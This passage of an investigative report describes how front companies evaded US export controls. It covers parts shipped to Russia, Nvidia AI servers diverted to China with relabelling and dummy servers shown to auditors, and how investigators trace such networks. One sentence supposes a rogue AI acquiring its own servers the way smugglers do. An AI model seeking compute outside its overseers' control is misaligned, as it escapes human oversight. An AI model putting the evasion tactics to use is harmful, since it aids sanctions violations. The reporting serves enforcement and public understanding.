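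Between August 2022 and September 2023, SH Brothers sent more than 250 shipments worth over $7 million to intermediaries abroad, according to BIS's *Order Temporarily Denying Export Privileges*. The shipments averaged about $28,000 each, and 27 of them, worth about $1.1 million in total, went to Suntronic, a front company in the Emirates. One Russian customer paid Suntronic about $15 million in roughly five months, so SH Brothers was probably only one of Suntronic's suppliers.

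In November 2022, US officials detained some of the shipments at John F. Kennedy Airport. Goltsev could not work out how they had noticed and wrote that "we will need to load from several companies". Nasriddinov founded SN Electronics on 30 January 2023 and registered it in his wife's name, at the address of a restaurant he owned.

An American firm had cancelled an SH Brothers order for electronic switches because the manufacturer allowed sales only to an end customer. Goltsev ordered them again through the new company, SN Electronics, which he described as a "prototype and design manufacturing company", and the American firm shipped them within days. Nasriddinov then sent the switches, worth almost $37,000, to Hong Kong. The seller had asked about the buyer but accepted a false answer. It might have caught the lie by looking up the company's address, which was a restaurant.

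Prosecutors say components from SH Brothers turned up in Russian weapons in Ukraine, and BIS names Ka-52 helicopters, Orlan-10 drones and T-72B3 tanks. Goltsev received 40 months in prison and Puzyreva 24, according to the Justice Department's *Canadian National Sentenced to 40 Months in Prison*. Nasriddinov also pleaded guilty, and the government seized about $1.68 million.

### Small orders from distributors

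Both networks depended on the way firms sell electronic parts. A chip maker sells in bulk to authorised distributors, which sell smaller lots, often through a website, to engineering firms, repair shops and resellers. The resellers sell again, sometimes to one another. After two or three sales the maker rarely knows where a chip is, and the last seller may know only that its buyer paid.

Small orders are easy to place in this market. Livshits told his colleagues to buy controlled semiconductors "5-10 pieces at a time", and suggested spreading one large order over companies in the United States, Estonia and Finland. Goltsev asked for separate invoices so that he could ship sensitive parts piecemeal. Splitting orders takes more work and creates more parcels, each of which a customs officer might open.

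BIS has asked firms that sell goods under the nine top-priority codes to get more information from their customers. *Commerce Department Publishes Best Practices to Prevent High-Priority Items From Being Diverted*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye, describes a sample form on which the buyer certifies the details of the sale. If the buyer lies, prosecutors can later use the form as evidence. Yermolenko had already signed a similar form as "director" of Strandway, promising that a signal generator would not be sent to another country.

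Even small purchases can lead to prison. Kamo Kirakosyan, an Armenian, posed as the buyer of American goods for the Russian company Vacuum.ru. Armenia was a plausible destination for the goods. The Insider's *U.S. court hands Armenian citizen two years in prison* (2026) reports that he bought a switching module for $2,316 and sputtering targets, used to make chips, for $1,870. He bought the targets after OFAC had sanctioned Vacuum.ru. A third purchase, of a machine for cleaning semiconductor parts, fell through. He earned just over $2,000 in all. German police detained him in July 2024, and Germany extradited him 13 months later. On 2 September 2026, a court in Texas sentenced him to 26 months in prison.

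Kirakosyan's case took more than two years from arrest to sentence, but parts can reach Russian weapons much faster. Ukrainian forces shot down a Geran-4 drone over the Kyiv region on 12 August 2026. Ukraine's military intelligence agency found timing chips in it with markings consistent with CTS Corporation, an Illinois manufacturer, and date codes as late as March 2026. The newest chips had therefore been sold, shipped to Russia, built into a drone in Tatarstan and launched within five and a half months of being made. Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, says such parts usually pass through three or four intermediaries.

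The same drone contained a power diode dated February 2026 from Vishay, a Pennsylvania company. Vishay said it had blocked all shipments to Russia since February 2022, and gave no explanation for the diode.

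## How did restricted AI chips reach China through front companies?

Boris Livshits could split his purchases for Russia into small orders because many distributors sold the chips. AI servers are much harder to buy that way. One batch of 27 that US prosecutors say went to China cost about $7.6 million, or roughly $281,000 each, more than 150 times what Sihai Cheng paid for a pressure transducer. Nvidia designed the chips in all the cases below, and only a few large firms, such as Supermicro and Lenovo, build them into servers. The buyer has to get a big order past the seller's compliance staff and ship pallets instead of parcels, and the end user needs a building with enough electricity to run the machines. A rogue AI that wanted its own servers would face the same obstacles, so smuggling to China is the closest precedent.

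The United States has required a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, to China since October 2022. The models in these cases, from oldest to newest, are the A100, the H100, the H200 and the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and GB300. The rules have changed several times. On 8 December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The same day, the Justice Department announced a large smuggling case that involved the H200 (Arnold & Porter, *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, 2025).

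### Four prosecutions

| Company that bought | Declared customer | Route to China | Amount | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor, Florida | Janford or another US company | Malaysia and Thailand | 400 A100 chips | Four men indicted, November 2025 |
| Hao Global, Texas | A US end user, then a Thai AI company | Singapore and Hong Kong, later Canada | About $160 million, including failed attempts | Owner and company pleaded guilty; two other men pleaded not guilty |
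| "Company-1", Southeast Asia | Company-1 itself | Taiwan and Southeast Asia | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million of it diverted in a few weeks | Three men indicted, March 2026; one pleaded not guilty |
| EarthMade Computer, California | Permitted end users abroad | Malaysia and Singapore | More than $300 million | Owner indicted, September 2026 |

Only the Hao Global row rests partly on a guilty plea. The others come from charges.

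Janford Realtor was the least convincing front company. It was registered as a property company in Tampa, but prosecutors say it never took part in a property deal. Its orders for supercomputers fit its stated business as poorly as the order for lasers fits the bakery in BIS's guidance. *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (Gerut, 2025) reports that one of the suppliers was Brian Raymond, whose Alabama firm had a licence to sell Nvidia chips. Prosecutors charged Raymond, the two men who controlled Janford and a fourth man, so a seller who should have questioned the order was allegedly part of the scheme. Two shipments reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the next two, which included ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100 chips.

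The Hao Global case, which the government called Operation Gatekeeper, is the best documented. The Wire China reconstructed it from court files, including the plea agreement of Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman. Hsu agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100 and H200 chips from Lenovo through Hao Global, a shell company he owned in Houston. Two Chinese companies paid for the chips through intermediaries in several Asian countries.

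Lenovo thought Hsu's first order was a domestic sale because he told its compliance staff in October 2024 that the end user was in the US. The order was for 60 circuit boards that each connect up to eight H100 chips, and it cost $10.8 million. The real buyer was in Shenzhen, and a courier took the boards from North Carolina through New York and Singapore to Hong Kong.

The second buyer was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company. It had one owner on paper, but a data-centre logistics firm in Shenzhen appears to have controlled it. Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same sum as a deposit on 300 more boards, worth $55.6 million. Livshits had moved money through his American shells in a similar way. Hsu named a Thai AI company as the end user this time, but BIS agents detained the chips when he tried to export them through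 Atlanta.

The group then switched to warehouses around New York City. Prosecutors allege that workers there covered Nvidia's name and barcodes with labels for an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", and that the export papers described the chips as "adapters" bound for Canada. In May 2025, agents acting on a tip removed the chips from a New Jersey warehouse. The smugglers thought thieves had taken them, so they paid a $1 million ransom to an undercover agent and sent three trucks to collect the chips, which BIS detained again. Prosecutors accuse Fanyue Gong of running the relabelling and Benlin Yuan of organising an inspection before the ransom. Both pleaded not guilty.

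Greg Lui owned EarthMade Computer, a reseller near Los Angeles. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) alleges that he used false paperwork and shipped goods through third countries. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. A shipping company normally moves servers for someone else, so a bank or supplier that saw those payments had reason to ask who the customer was. Lui allegedly sent 27 servers from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur, and a co-conspirator later told a Malaysian official that they had gone on to a buyer in China.

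### The dummy servers

The largest case involves Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the seller, Supermicro, in 1993, sat on its board and ran business development. Prosecutors charged him along with Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in the company's Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. Liaw pleaded not guilty, and Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Supermicro is not a defendant, and its chief executive says the three men deceived the company.

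According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, the servers went from assembly in the United States to Supermicro's sites in Taiwan, and then to an unnamed customer in Southeast Asia that prosecutors call Company-1. Brokers then allegedly had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. Company-1 bought $2.5 billion worth of servers from 2024 onwards, a figure that headlines often give as the value of the smuggled servers. Prosecutors tie at least $510 million to a specific period of diversion, for servers sold between late April and mid-May 2025. At the price Lui allegedly paid, that would buy about 1,800 servers, or around 14,500 chips if each server held eight. The true number may be lower, because some of Company-1's servers had newer and more expensive chips.

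Gerut (2026) reports in *Supermicro’s co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China* that Company-1 became one of Supermicro's 15 largest customers. The compliance team noticed its growth, put holds on shipments and began audits. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds removed. They say Chang also arranged for a "friendly" auditor, worked with Company-1's executives to manage the auditors' access, and helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

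The auditors also needed to see servers. Prosecutors allege that the group filled Company-1's warehouses with dummies, non-working replicas of Supermicro machines, after the real ones had gone to China. In December 2025 the Commerce Department was about to carry out a post-shipment verification, a visit to check that exported goods are still with the declared customer. To prepare, Sun and another broker allegedly took dummies out of their boxes, used a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked them in Supermicro boxes.

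An inspector who counted the boxes would have found the expected number, and one who opened a few might have found that the stickers matched the invoice, since stickers can be moved from one machine to another. Switching on a handful of machines would have exposed the replicas. A simpler clue was that the servers were still in boxes in December. That needed explaining even if every label was right, because a cloud company that had bought hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers in the spring would probably have been running them by then. Idle servers earn nothing and lose value as newer chips come out.

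In the transducer case, MKS's Shanghai office had shown its auditors a false set of books. Company-1 allegedly went further and showed its visitors fake servers. This was probably worth the labour because each server cost so much, whereas making a replica of a $1,800 gauge would hardly have been worthwhile.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, bought far more chips than Hao Global or Janford, and probably far more than EarthMade. But nobody has proved that it sent any to China, and it denies wrongdoing. No charges were public as of 1 December 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

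In three years, Megaspeed went from an inactive Chinese gaming subsidiary to one of Asia's biggest buyers of advanced US chips, according to Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026), which quotes CNN. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) reports that the company has acquired $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware since 2023, including more than 136,000 chips.

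Nvidia gave US officials a figure for the chips that its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed. Bloomberg found that this figure was 50,000 too low, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). That would put Nvidia's count at about 86,000. The gap suggests that Nvidia, which sells largely through other firms, had a poor idea of how many chips one of its biggest customers in the region owned, but it does not mean that 50,000 chips went to China.

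Finding the chips was also difficult. In November 2025 Nvidia told Bloomberg that its checks had found nothing out of place. A month later, according to Stanciuc, it said it had visited more warehouses where the missing machines were, but gave no number. Nvidia also told Washington that it had visited eight data-centre operators, and two of them denied having any of Megaspeed's equipment.

Nvidia says it barred all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, but Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, that November. The chips may have come from Aivres Systems, a California server maker with ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese firm that Washington blacklisted in 2023. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), which summarises internal records that Reuters obtained, reports that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary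 recorded an $804 million order for GB300 equipment from Aivres in July 2025. The two sums are close, but nobody has established that the order and the imports were the same equipment. If they were, a chip maker's refusal to sell to a customer does little when other firms can still supply that customer.

It is also unclear who was in charge of Megaspeed. Reuters describes it as once controlled by Alice Huang, whom US officials suspect of spying for China. China denies the accusation, and Megaspeed says she left in August 2025. Nvidia's general counsel told a White House official that she was "not as important" in the company as she claimed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, resigned in November 2026 because of reports that they had a relationship. Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later.

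Megaspeed's internal records cover 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, totaling $13.3 billion. They do not identify who used the computing power or any hardware that reached China, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). The total counts deposits, amendments and overlapping deals, so it is much larger than what Megaspeed bought. The New York Times has separately traced nearly 400 Nvidia servers to firms tied to Alice Huang, according to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (2026).

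The US government was slow to act on its suspicions. The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) gives the official timeline. The Commerce Department began its inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025. In June, federal agents visited the company in Singapore and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The United States did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, about two years after the inquiry began.

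Nvidia's defence depends on what it knew. BIS can send a seller an "is informed" letter, telling it that sales to a particular customer need a licence. Nvidia says it never received one about Megaspeed and blocked the company voluntarily. But a seller can have knowledge in the legal sense without a letter, so Nvidia's own checks on Megaspeed matter. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that, after Jensen Huang's 11-hour interview with two House committees on 1 December, the Republican majority said he could not recall or did not know what those checks were. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on one of the committees, said Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had gone to China. Meeks did not say that they were Megaspeed's, and Huang said in his prepared statement that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any.

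Several inquiries were still open in early December. Nvidia's board had commissioned one, and the chairmen of three House committees had asked Nvidia and a senior Commerce official to appear before Congress, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had agreed to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December, according to CBS News' *Lutnick agrees to testify as Bessent blames him* (2026).

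### Renting chips abroad

Many of Megaspeed's customers would not have needed smuggled chips, because US export controls mostly restricted where chips went. Until November 2026, it was mostly legal for an engineer in Hangzhou to log in to a server in Malaysia. Chinese firms rented computing power in Southeast Asia on a large scale.

Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, was one of Megaspeed's main customers. Two entries from March 2025 record refundable deposits of $2.12 billion and $1.52 billion for access to Blackwell systems, under an agreement that runs to March 2028. The first deposit is more than 13 times the value of everything Hao Global shipped or tried to ship. To house its equipment, Megaspeed agreed to pay $897 million over seven years for 96 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia.

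But it was not always clear whether a Chinese customer was renting chips or buying them. Rules from 2023 were meant to curb shipments of restricted chips acquired on behalf of Chinese firms. If a Chinese customer pays a deposit on a set number of machines that a foreign data centre does not yet have, the deal starts to look like a purchase in someone else's name. Reuters could not establish whether the Apex deals went through or whether the parties obtained any licences they needed. Washington blacklisted Apex on the same day as Megaspeed, and Alibaba disputes the listing.

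Politicians do not always distinguish renting chips remotely from smuggling them. At the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, committee chairman Tim Scott listed remote access alongside chip smuggling as a way to "evade or outright violate" the controls, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Most of the renting would have defeated the purpose of the law without breaking it. Since November, certain foreign data centres have needed a licence to provide significant computing capacity to Chinese firms.

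Although renting was legal, some buyers probably smuggled chips because they wanted machines under their own control. Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that schemes like Hao Global's could hardly supply the hundred thousand or more chips that frontier AI development needs, but might supply smaller clusters to research institutes or military users. Such users may be unwilling to run sensitive work on a foreign company's servers. Nvidia disputes the claim about military users, saying China has plenty of domestic chips for its armed forces.

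Renting may not have satisfied every AI company either. An anonymous US official told Reuters that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, may have trained a model on Blackwell chips, which remain under export controls. The new licence rule could push more firms towards smuggling, while legal sales of the H200 make smuggling less attractive.

### Insiders, cloud companies and middlemen

Company-1's purchases worried Supermicro's compliance team, which acted but failed, according to prosecutors, because a board member and a regional manager were working against it. Qiang Hu had similarly used his position at MKS Shanghai to get transducers past the company's controls. Raymond's role was simpler because he owned his Alabama firm, and Lui ran EarthMade. Hsu had no known helper inside Lenovo and had to lie to its compliance staff about each order.

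Insiders can also make a company's internal reviews less reliable. In 2024 a Supermicro director examined 11 export transactions and found no evidence of attempts to evade the controls, although the alleged scheme was under way during part of that year. Supermicro had pleaded guilty in 2006 to illegally exporting servers to Iran.

Company-1 needed a reason to buy thousands of servers, and the false leases suggest that it posed as a business that would run them. Cloud and AI companies make good cover because they buy servers in bulk and often put them in other firms' buildings, and many are only a few years old. BIS treats a customer with little business background as a red flag, but sellers of AI servers deal with new companies all the time. Hsu also chose an AI company in Thailand as his false end user. The cover is hard to keep up, because a real cloud company has landlords, electricity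 contracts and customers that a checker can ask about.

Most of the people in these cases appear to have acted for money. An FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold to the Chinese government, but the evidence in the Hao Global case points to commercial buyers and traders. Gong's company in New York provided IT services to internet cafes, supermarkets and karaoke businesses. Yuan was co-chief executive of an American subsidiary of a Chinese data-centre company. A colleague at the parent company said in a group chat that they were helping to recover the lost chips because Fortune Global was a "best friend".

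Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told The Wire China that many smugglers seem to be opportunists, such as a trading company in another line of business that discovers how profitable reselling AI chips is. A hidden buyer can therefore hire people who already have companies, warehouses and suppliers, and arresting one group leaves others in the trade. In two instances, pallets of Nvidia chips bound for the New Jersey warehouse came from a vendor in Massachusetts instead of from Hsu.

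## How do investigators find a network and take it apart?

Some of these opportunists give themselves away to the seller, and investigators have the least work to do when the seller then reports them.

### A tip from the sellers

In May 2023, Tommy Shad English of Atlanta, Matthew Kelly of New York and Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong began looking for AI servers to send to China through Thailand, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese national and two U.S. citizens charged with conspiring to smuggle*. The allegations in this paragraph come from criminal complaints. In October 2023 English ordered 750 servers from a Californian manufacturer for about $170 million, supposedly for a Thai company. The order included 600 servers with chips that needed a licence for export to China, and English signed a certificate that none were going there. In January 2024 he paid more than $20 million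 towards the order.

He then asked the manufacturer to add Kelly and Zheng to an e-mail thread about its compliance review. The manufacturer pointed out that Zheng's company was in China and found it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the thread. In early February the chip designer tried to confirm the end user in Thailand but could not, and the sale fell through. English tried again in April with a different Thai company and an order for 500 servers, but that deal also failed.

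The prosecutors' announcement does not name the two American firms. *‘Do Not Mention China’* (Lucas, 2026) reports that they were Nvidia and Supermicro and that, according to the complaint, both tipped off federal law enforcement. The manufacturer had the buyers' names, the signed certificates and the record of a $20 million transfer, and it had not shipped any servers.

Nvidia told Lucas that the case shows its checks work well. They worked here, but against buyers who had copied a man with a Chinese company into a compliance review. Prosecutors allege that around the same time, Supermicro's co-founder was helping another customer get past the company's compliance staff. Whether investigators get a tip depends on which employees handle the order.

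### Parts in the wreckage

A British company sold pressure transmitters, similar to the instruments that Sihai Cheng sent to Iran, to a trading firm in Taipei. The firm did not say where the transmitters were going, so the company had nothing to report. Investigators learned that they had gone to North Korea only after some turned up in the debris of the Unha-3 rocket it launched in December 2012.

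The UN Panel of Experts (2016) tried to trace who had bought such parts. A maker can often look up a serial number in its sales records and name the first buyer, and investigators then ask that buyer who got the part next. The method fails if the part has no serial number. In a drone that crashed in South Korea in 2014, the Panel could name the buyers of a Czech engine and a Canadian control board, but it could not trace a Japanese radio receiver that had no serial number.

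Royal Team Corporation (RTC) bought the rocket's transmitters in two lots, in December 2006 and May 2010, and passed them to Korea Chonbok Trading Corporation in Pyongyang. RTC told the Panel that it carried the second lot by hand on flights from Taipei through Beijing without declaring it to customs. A Taipei court had already sentenced two RTC employees over similar exports. Because RTC did not declare the 2010 lot, an analyst searching trade data would have found no record of it.

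RTC first told the Panel that no money for the second lot had crossed a border. Chonbok owed RTC €28,350, and another Taipei company owed about the same amount to North Korea's organiser of trade fairs. RTC said the Taipei company had paid RTC and Chonbok had paid the organiser, which settled both debts. Later RTC said that Chonbok had paid it in cash in Pyongyang and that it had handed the money to the organiser. It had no records to support either account. For the 2006 lot, the Panel found a transfer of €71,700 from a bank in Malaysia. The sender was the local representative of Bank of East Land, which the Security Council later sanctioned. The Panel asked Malaysia about the transfer but had received no reply when it published its report.

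The tracing identified the broker, the customer, the route and one payment, but more than nine years after the first purchase. South Korea sanctioned RTC in March 2016. An official brochure for that spring's trade fair in Pyongyang still named the company as a foreign partner, according to OpenSanctions' public database entry *Royal Team Corporation*.

Common parts are much harder to trace. The Herald's *DPRK used US, UK components on rocket* reports that the Panel could not link the rocket's South Korean parts to individual companies. Conflict Armament Research, which documents recovered weapons, later found about 290 foreign components from 26 companies in a North Korean missile that fell in Ukraine, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Juche 112 Year' Era Also Used*. But Katsu Furukawa, a former Panel member quoted by Arab News, thought most of the parts in one of the group's photographs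 were widely available. In his experience, a few special items such as pressure transmitters and flight computers make tracing possible. Since the Panel closed in 2024, nobody has had a UN mandate to do this work on North Korea.

### Trade data and company registers

AI chips end up in data centres and leave no wreckage to examine, so researchers look for them in public records. *Covert Compute* (C4ADS, 2026) combined Chinese public procurement records, trade data from Southeast Asia, and corporate data on who owns and runs the companies involved. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that traders had diverted to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth about $268,000, roughly the price of one AI server.

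In *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, in about six months. The buyers often put the chips in large orders covering many products, and the sellers were often regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia goods. One state institute bought four A100 chips for a "communications management platform". C4ADS checked company records and found that the supplier belonged to a state-linked technology group and was not an authorised Nvidia distributor.

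The university contracts are weaker evidence of smuggling than the trade records, which show when a shipment crossed the border. A contract from 2025 proves that an A100 was sold in China, but the chip may have entered the country before the United States began to control it in October 2022.

A smaller investigation, All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025), combined trade data with a trade association's records. It found six shipments of A100 and H100 chips, worth $642,060, in the trade data. One shipper, Etron Vietnam, had sent A100s to a company in Hong Kong. The trade association's records linked Etron Vietnam, despite its name, to the website of a Chinese company, ETRON Global.

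C4ADS had used similar methods before. In 2024, it and the New York Times searched more than 100,000 Chinese procurement documents and found 12 state-affiliated buyers (C4ADS 2024). C4ADS also found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers from Taiwan and send similar ones to Beijing.

These searches only find goods that somebody described correctly on a form. Prosecutors allege that chips in the Hao Global case were labelled "adapters", and these searches would miss them. C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the problem, and a rough comparison suggests the gap is large. At the roughly $30,000 per chip that the universities paid, $13.4 million would buy about 450 chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers sent China the equivalent of at least 290,000 H100 chips through 2025.

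### From one company to the next

Once investigators know one company in a network, they look for others that share something with it. The UN Panel did this after a member state seized five containers of machinery, components and measuring devices on their way from the Chinese port of Dalian to Syria.

| Detail checked | What the Panel found | Where it led |
|---|---|---|
| Shipper | Dandong Yongxinghe sent the cargo, and Leader, a Hong Kong company, arranged it for a North Korean arms exporter | Two Chinese firms |
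| Phone number | The Syrian recipient shared one with Handasieh | A front for Syria's weapons research centre |
| Director | Leader's director, Cai Guang, owned Dalian Union and did most of the buying | A third Chinese firm |
| Bank account | Dalian Union paid through an account belonging to Sunny, in Hong Kong | A payment company, dissolved in July 2013 |
| Address | Dandong Yongxinghe shared one with a branch of Korea Taesong Trading | A North Korean firm under US and EU sanctions |

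None of the foreign suppliers knew that the goods were going to Syria. A Japanese supplier asked who the end user was, but Dandong Yongxinghe refused to answer. The supplier dealt with only one of the five companies and could not see the others.

Some links between companies are much stronger than others. Suppose investigators learn that Larkmere Trading, the invented company with only a mailbox, has bought gauges for the missile workshop. Larkmere shares its address, which belongs to a corporate-services firm, with 600 other companies, most of them probably innocent. Two of the 600 gave the company registry the same phone number as Larkmere. One of those two has also received money from the account that paid for the gauges, so investigators should examine it first.

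Payments are often the best link because somebody has to provide real money. For the Czech engine in the crashed drone, the buyer on paper was a Hong Kong company that the city's registry had no record of. The seller delivered the engine to a second firm in Beijing, which was supposed to pay for it. The money came instead from the personal account of the legal representative of a third firm, the drone maker Microfly. The Panel thought the second firm might have been brought in for that one shipment.

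Matching names is riskier. US authorities arrested a North Korean, Kim Song Il, in July 2015 after he bought six pairs of military night-vision goggles and tried to export them to China. The Panel then found a man with the same name and country of residence, but Cambodian nationality, listed in Hong Kong's company register as director of two companies. He could be the same man with a second passport, or a different man. The Panel also notes that Korean names have several spellings in the Latin alphabet, so no list of aliases is complete.

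### Banks, undercover agents and witnesses

Bank reports can reveal a network through payments alone, as FinCEN's work on Iran's shadow banking showed. But customers can learn what makes a bank suspicious. Chinpo Shipping, a Singapore company that made payments for a North Korean shipping line, stopped putting ships' names on its transfer forms in the second half of 2010. Its director, Tan Cheng Hoe, said that the bank in the United States asked more questions when it saw a ship's name, and that some banks refused the payment.

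Tan also said that Bank of China's Singapore branch had advised him to leave the names out. China told the Panel that the bank had followed the relevant regulations. Whether or not the branch gave that advice, Chinpo had learned from the American bank's questions what to hide. Singapore prosecuted Chinpo over its payments only after Panama stopped the North Korean ship *Chong Chon Gang* in July 2013. Chinpo had paid a shipping agent $72,016.76 for the voyage. The Singapore court found that the company had applied for 605 transfers, worth $40 million, for North Koreans between 2009 and 2013.

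Undercover agents can get evidence that suspects would not put on a form. In the Hao Global case, the fake ransom deal gave prosecutors a payment and a pickup that they could tie to particular people. Such an operation needs a lead, which here was the tip that had brought agents to the warehouse.

Seized messages mainly help prove what the suspects knew. English could have claimed that he believed his own certificate and that the Thai company had deceived him, but his group chat, titled "GPU Partnership", makes that defense difficult. In June 2023 Kelly wrote that the seller needed more details about English's company, and English replied that he had faked them weeks earlier. In July Zheng posted what the chips were selling for in China. In March 2024 Kelly drafted a message to possible partners that mentioned customers in China, and 28 minutes later Zheng told him to remove the mention of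 China. When Kelly said that others had already heard about it, Zheng answered that "no one can hold it as evidence" against them.

In *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, Gerut (2026) counts more than a dozen such exchanges in the court records. Encryption stops outsiders from reading a message in transit, but it does not protect the copy on a participant's phone. Smugglers keep leaving evidence in these messages, partly because they have to discuss prices, deliveries and cover stories with people in other countries, as Cheng did with his Iranian customer.

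People involved in a network can explain what its documents leave out. American prosecutors can ask a judge for a shorter sentence for a defendant who helps them against others, and even a defendant who doesn't help has to admit facts when pleading guilty. Alan Hao Hsu's plea agreement is one of the main sources on how Hao Global bought chips for Chinese customers. In Singapore, a Chinpo employee said she had been told to remind people by e-mail to leave out the ships' names, and a colleague explained that the United States would otherwise block the money. The transfer forms could show only that the names had disappeared. Such accounts can be unreliable, however. RTC's managers gave the Panel two incompatible stories about one payment.

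### What governments can do with the evidence

| Measure | Does it need a foreign government? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest in the United States | No | Zheng, in court in California the day after his arrest |
| Arrest abroad and extradition | Yes | Alexander Suvorov, from Sweden |
| Seizure of goods | Not inside the United States; elsewhere, yes | 50 H200 chips in the Janford case; the five containers for Syria |
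| US sanctions or the Entity List | No | Megaspeed |
| UN sanctions | Yes, the Security Council must agree | Bank of East Land |
| Civil fine | Not to impose it, but often to collect it | Applied Materials |

Investigators also need foreign help to gather evidence, since they usually can't get a foreign firm's records without it. The UN Panel often got no answer to its questions, even though it had a mandate from the Security Council. Myanmar ignored its questions about a company named on a shipping document, and Russia refused to answer any inquiry based on another country's own sanctions.

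Fines mostly fall on established companies, which have money and customers in the United States. A shell company like Larkmere has no money to pay a fine, and its owner can abandon it. Gerut reports that in the year to May 2026 BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology for China. At least $347 million came from two large American firms. BIS fined Applied Materials $252 million for shipping $126 million of chip-making equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary. Cadence Design Systems agreed to pay BIS $95 million and admitted that employees had transferred chip-design technology to a Chinese university.

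Large fines may still hurt front companies indirectly, by making their suppliers more careful. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that pending bills could raise the penalties further and that the government has slowed its training and outreach for companies. Small resellers probably need that help more than Applied Materials does.

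In the CyberScoop opinion piece *We’re only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* (2026), Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another Washington think tank, argues that export controls do not stop Chinese firms from buying controlled goods inside the country. Prosecutors therefore often charge smugglers only with evading customs. This gap in the law is narrower than he suggests, because the government can bring conspiracy charges by proving that people planned an illegal export. English, Kelly and Zheng face such charges even though they never received a server.

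### Staff, money and delay

BIS, a small agency, does much of this work. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reports that BIS's funded positions rose from 403 in fiscal year 2013 to 585 in 2024, while its funding roughly doubled. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term plan for its staffing needs. BIS received $235 million for fiscal year 2026 and has asked for $450 million for 2027, according to Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027 impacting export controls enforcement*. The 2027 request covers 1,077 positions, which Gerut reports would double the workforce.

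The enforcement branch would grow fastest, from $122 million to $301 million, with 370 more positions. Torres Trade Law, a law firm, reports that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that investigators have more cases and leads than they can handle. If so, more tips and better data alone would not lead to many more prosecutions. Underfunding may not be the only obstacle. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) reports that former officials accuse the department of failing to act on evidence of chip smuggling.

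The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also sends officials abroad for end-use checks on declared buyers. Its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) calls these checks critical. They require staff in the country and the host government's permission. Congress has paid for new export control officers in Taiwan and Finland, and the 2027 request includes 40 officers abroad. A visit can still fail if the buyer deceives the inspectors, as the dummy servers in the Supermicro case were meant to do. Avellar and Grunewald add that one of the defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

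Cases also take a long time. The table gives the time from the first known purchase, order or payment to the first public charge or arrest, for cases where both dates are known.

| Case | First known deal | Charge or arrest | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baoxia Liu, parts for Iran | May 2007 | January 2024 | Almost 17 years |
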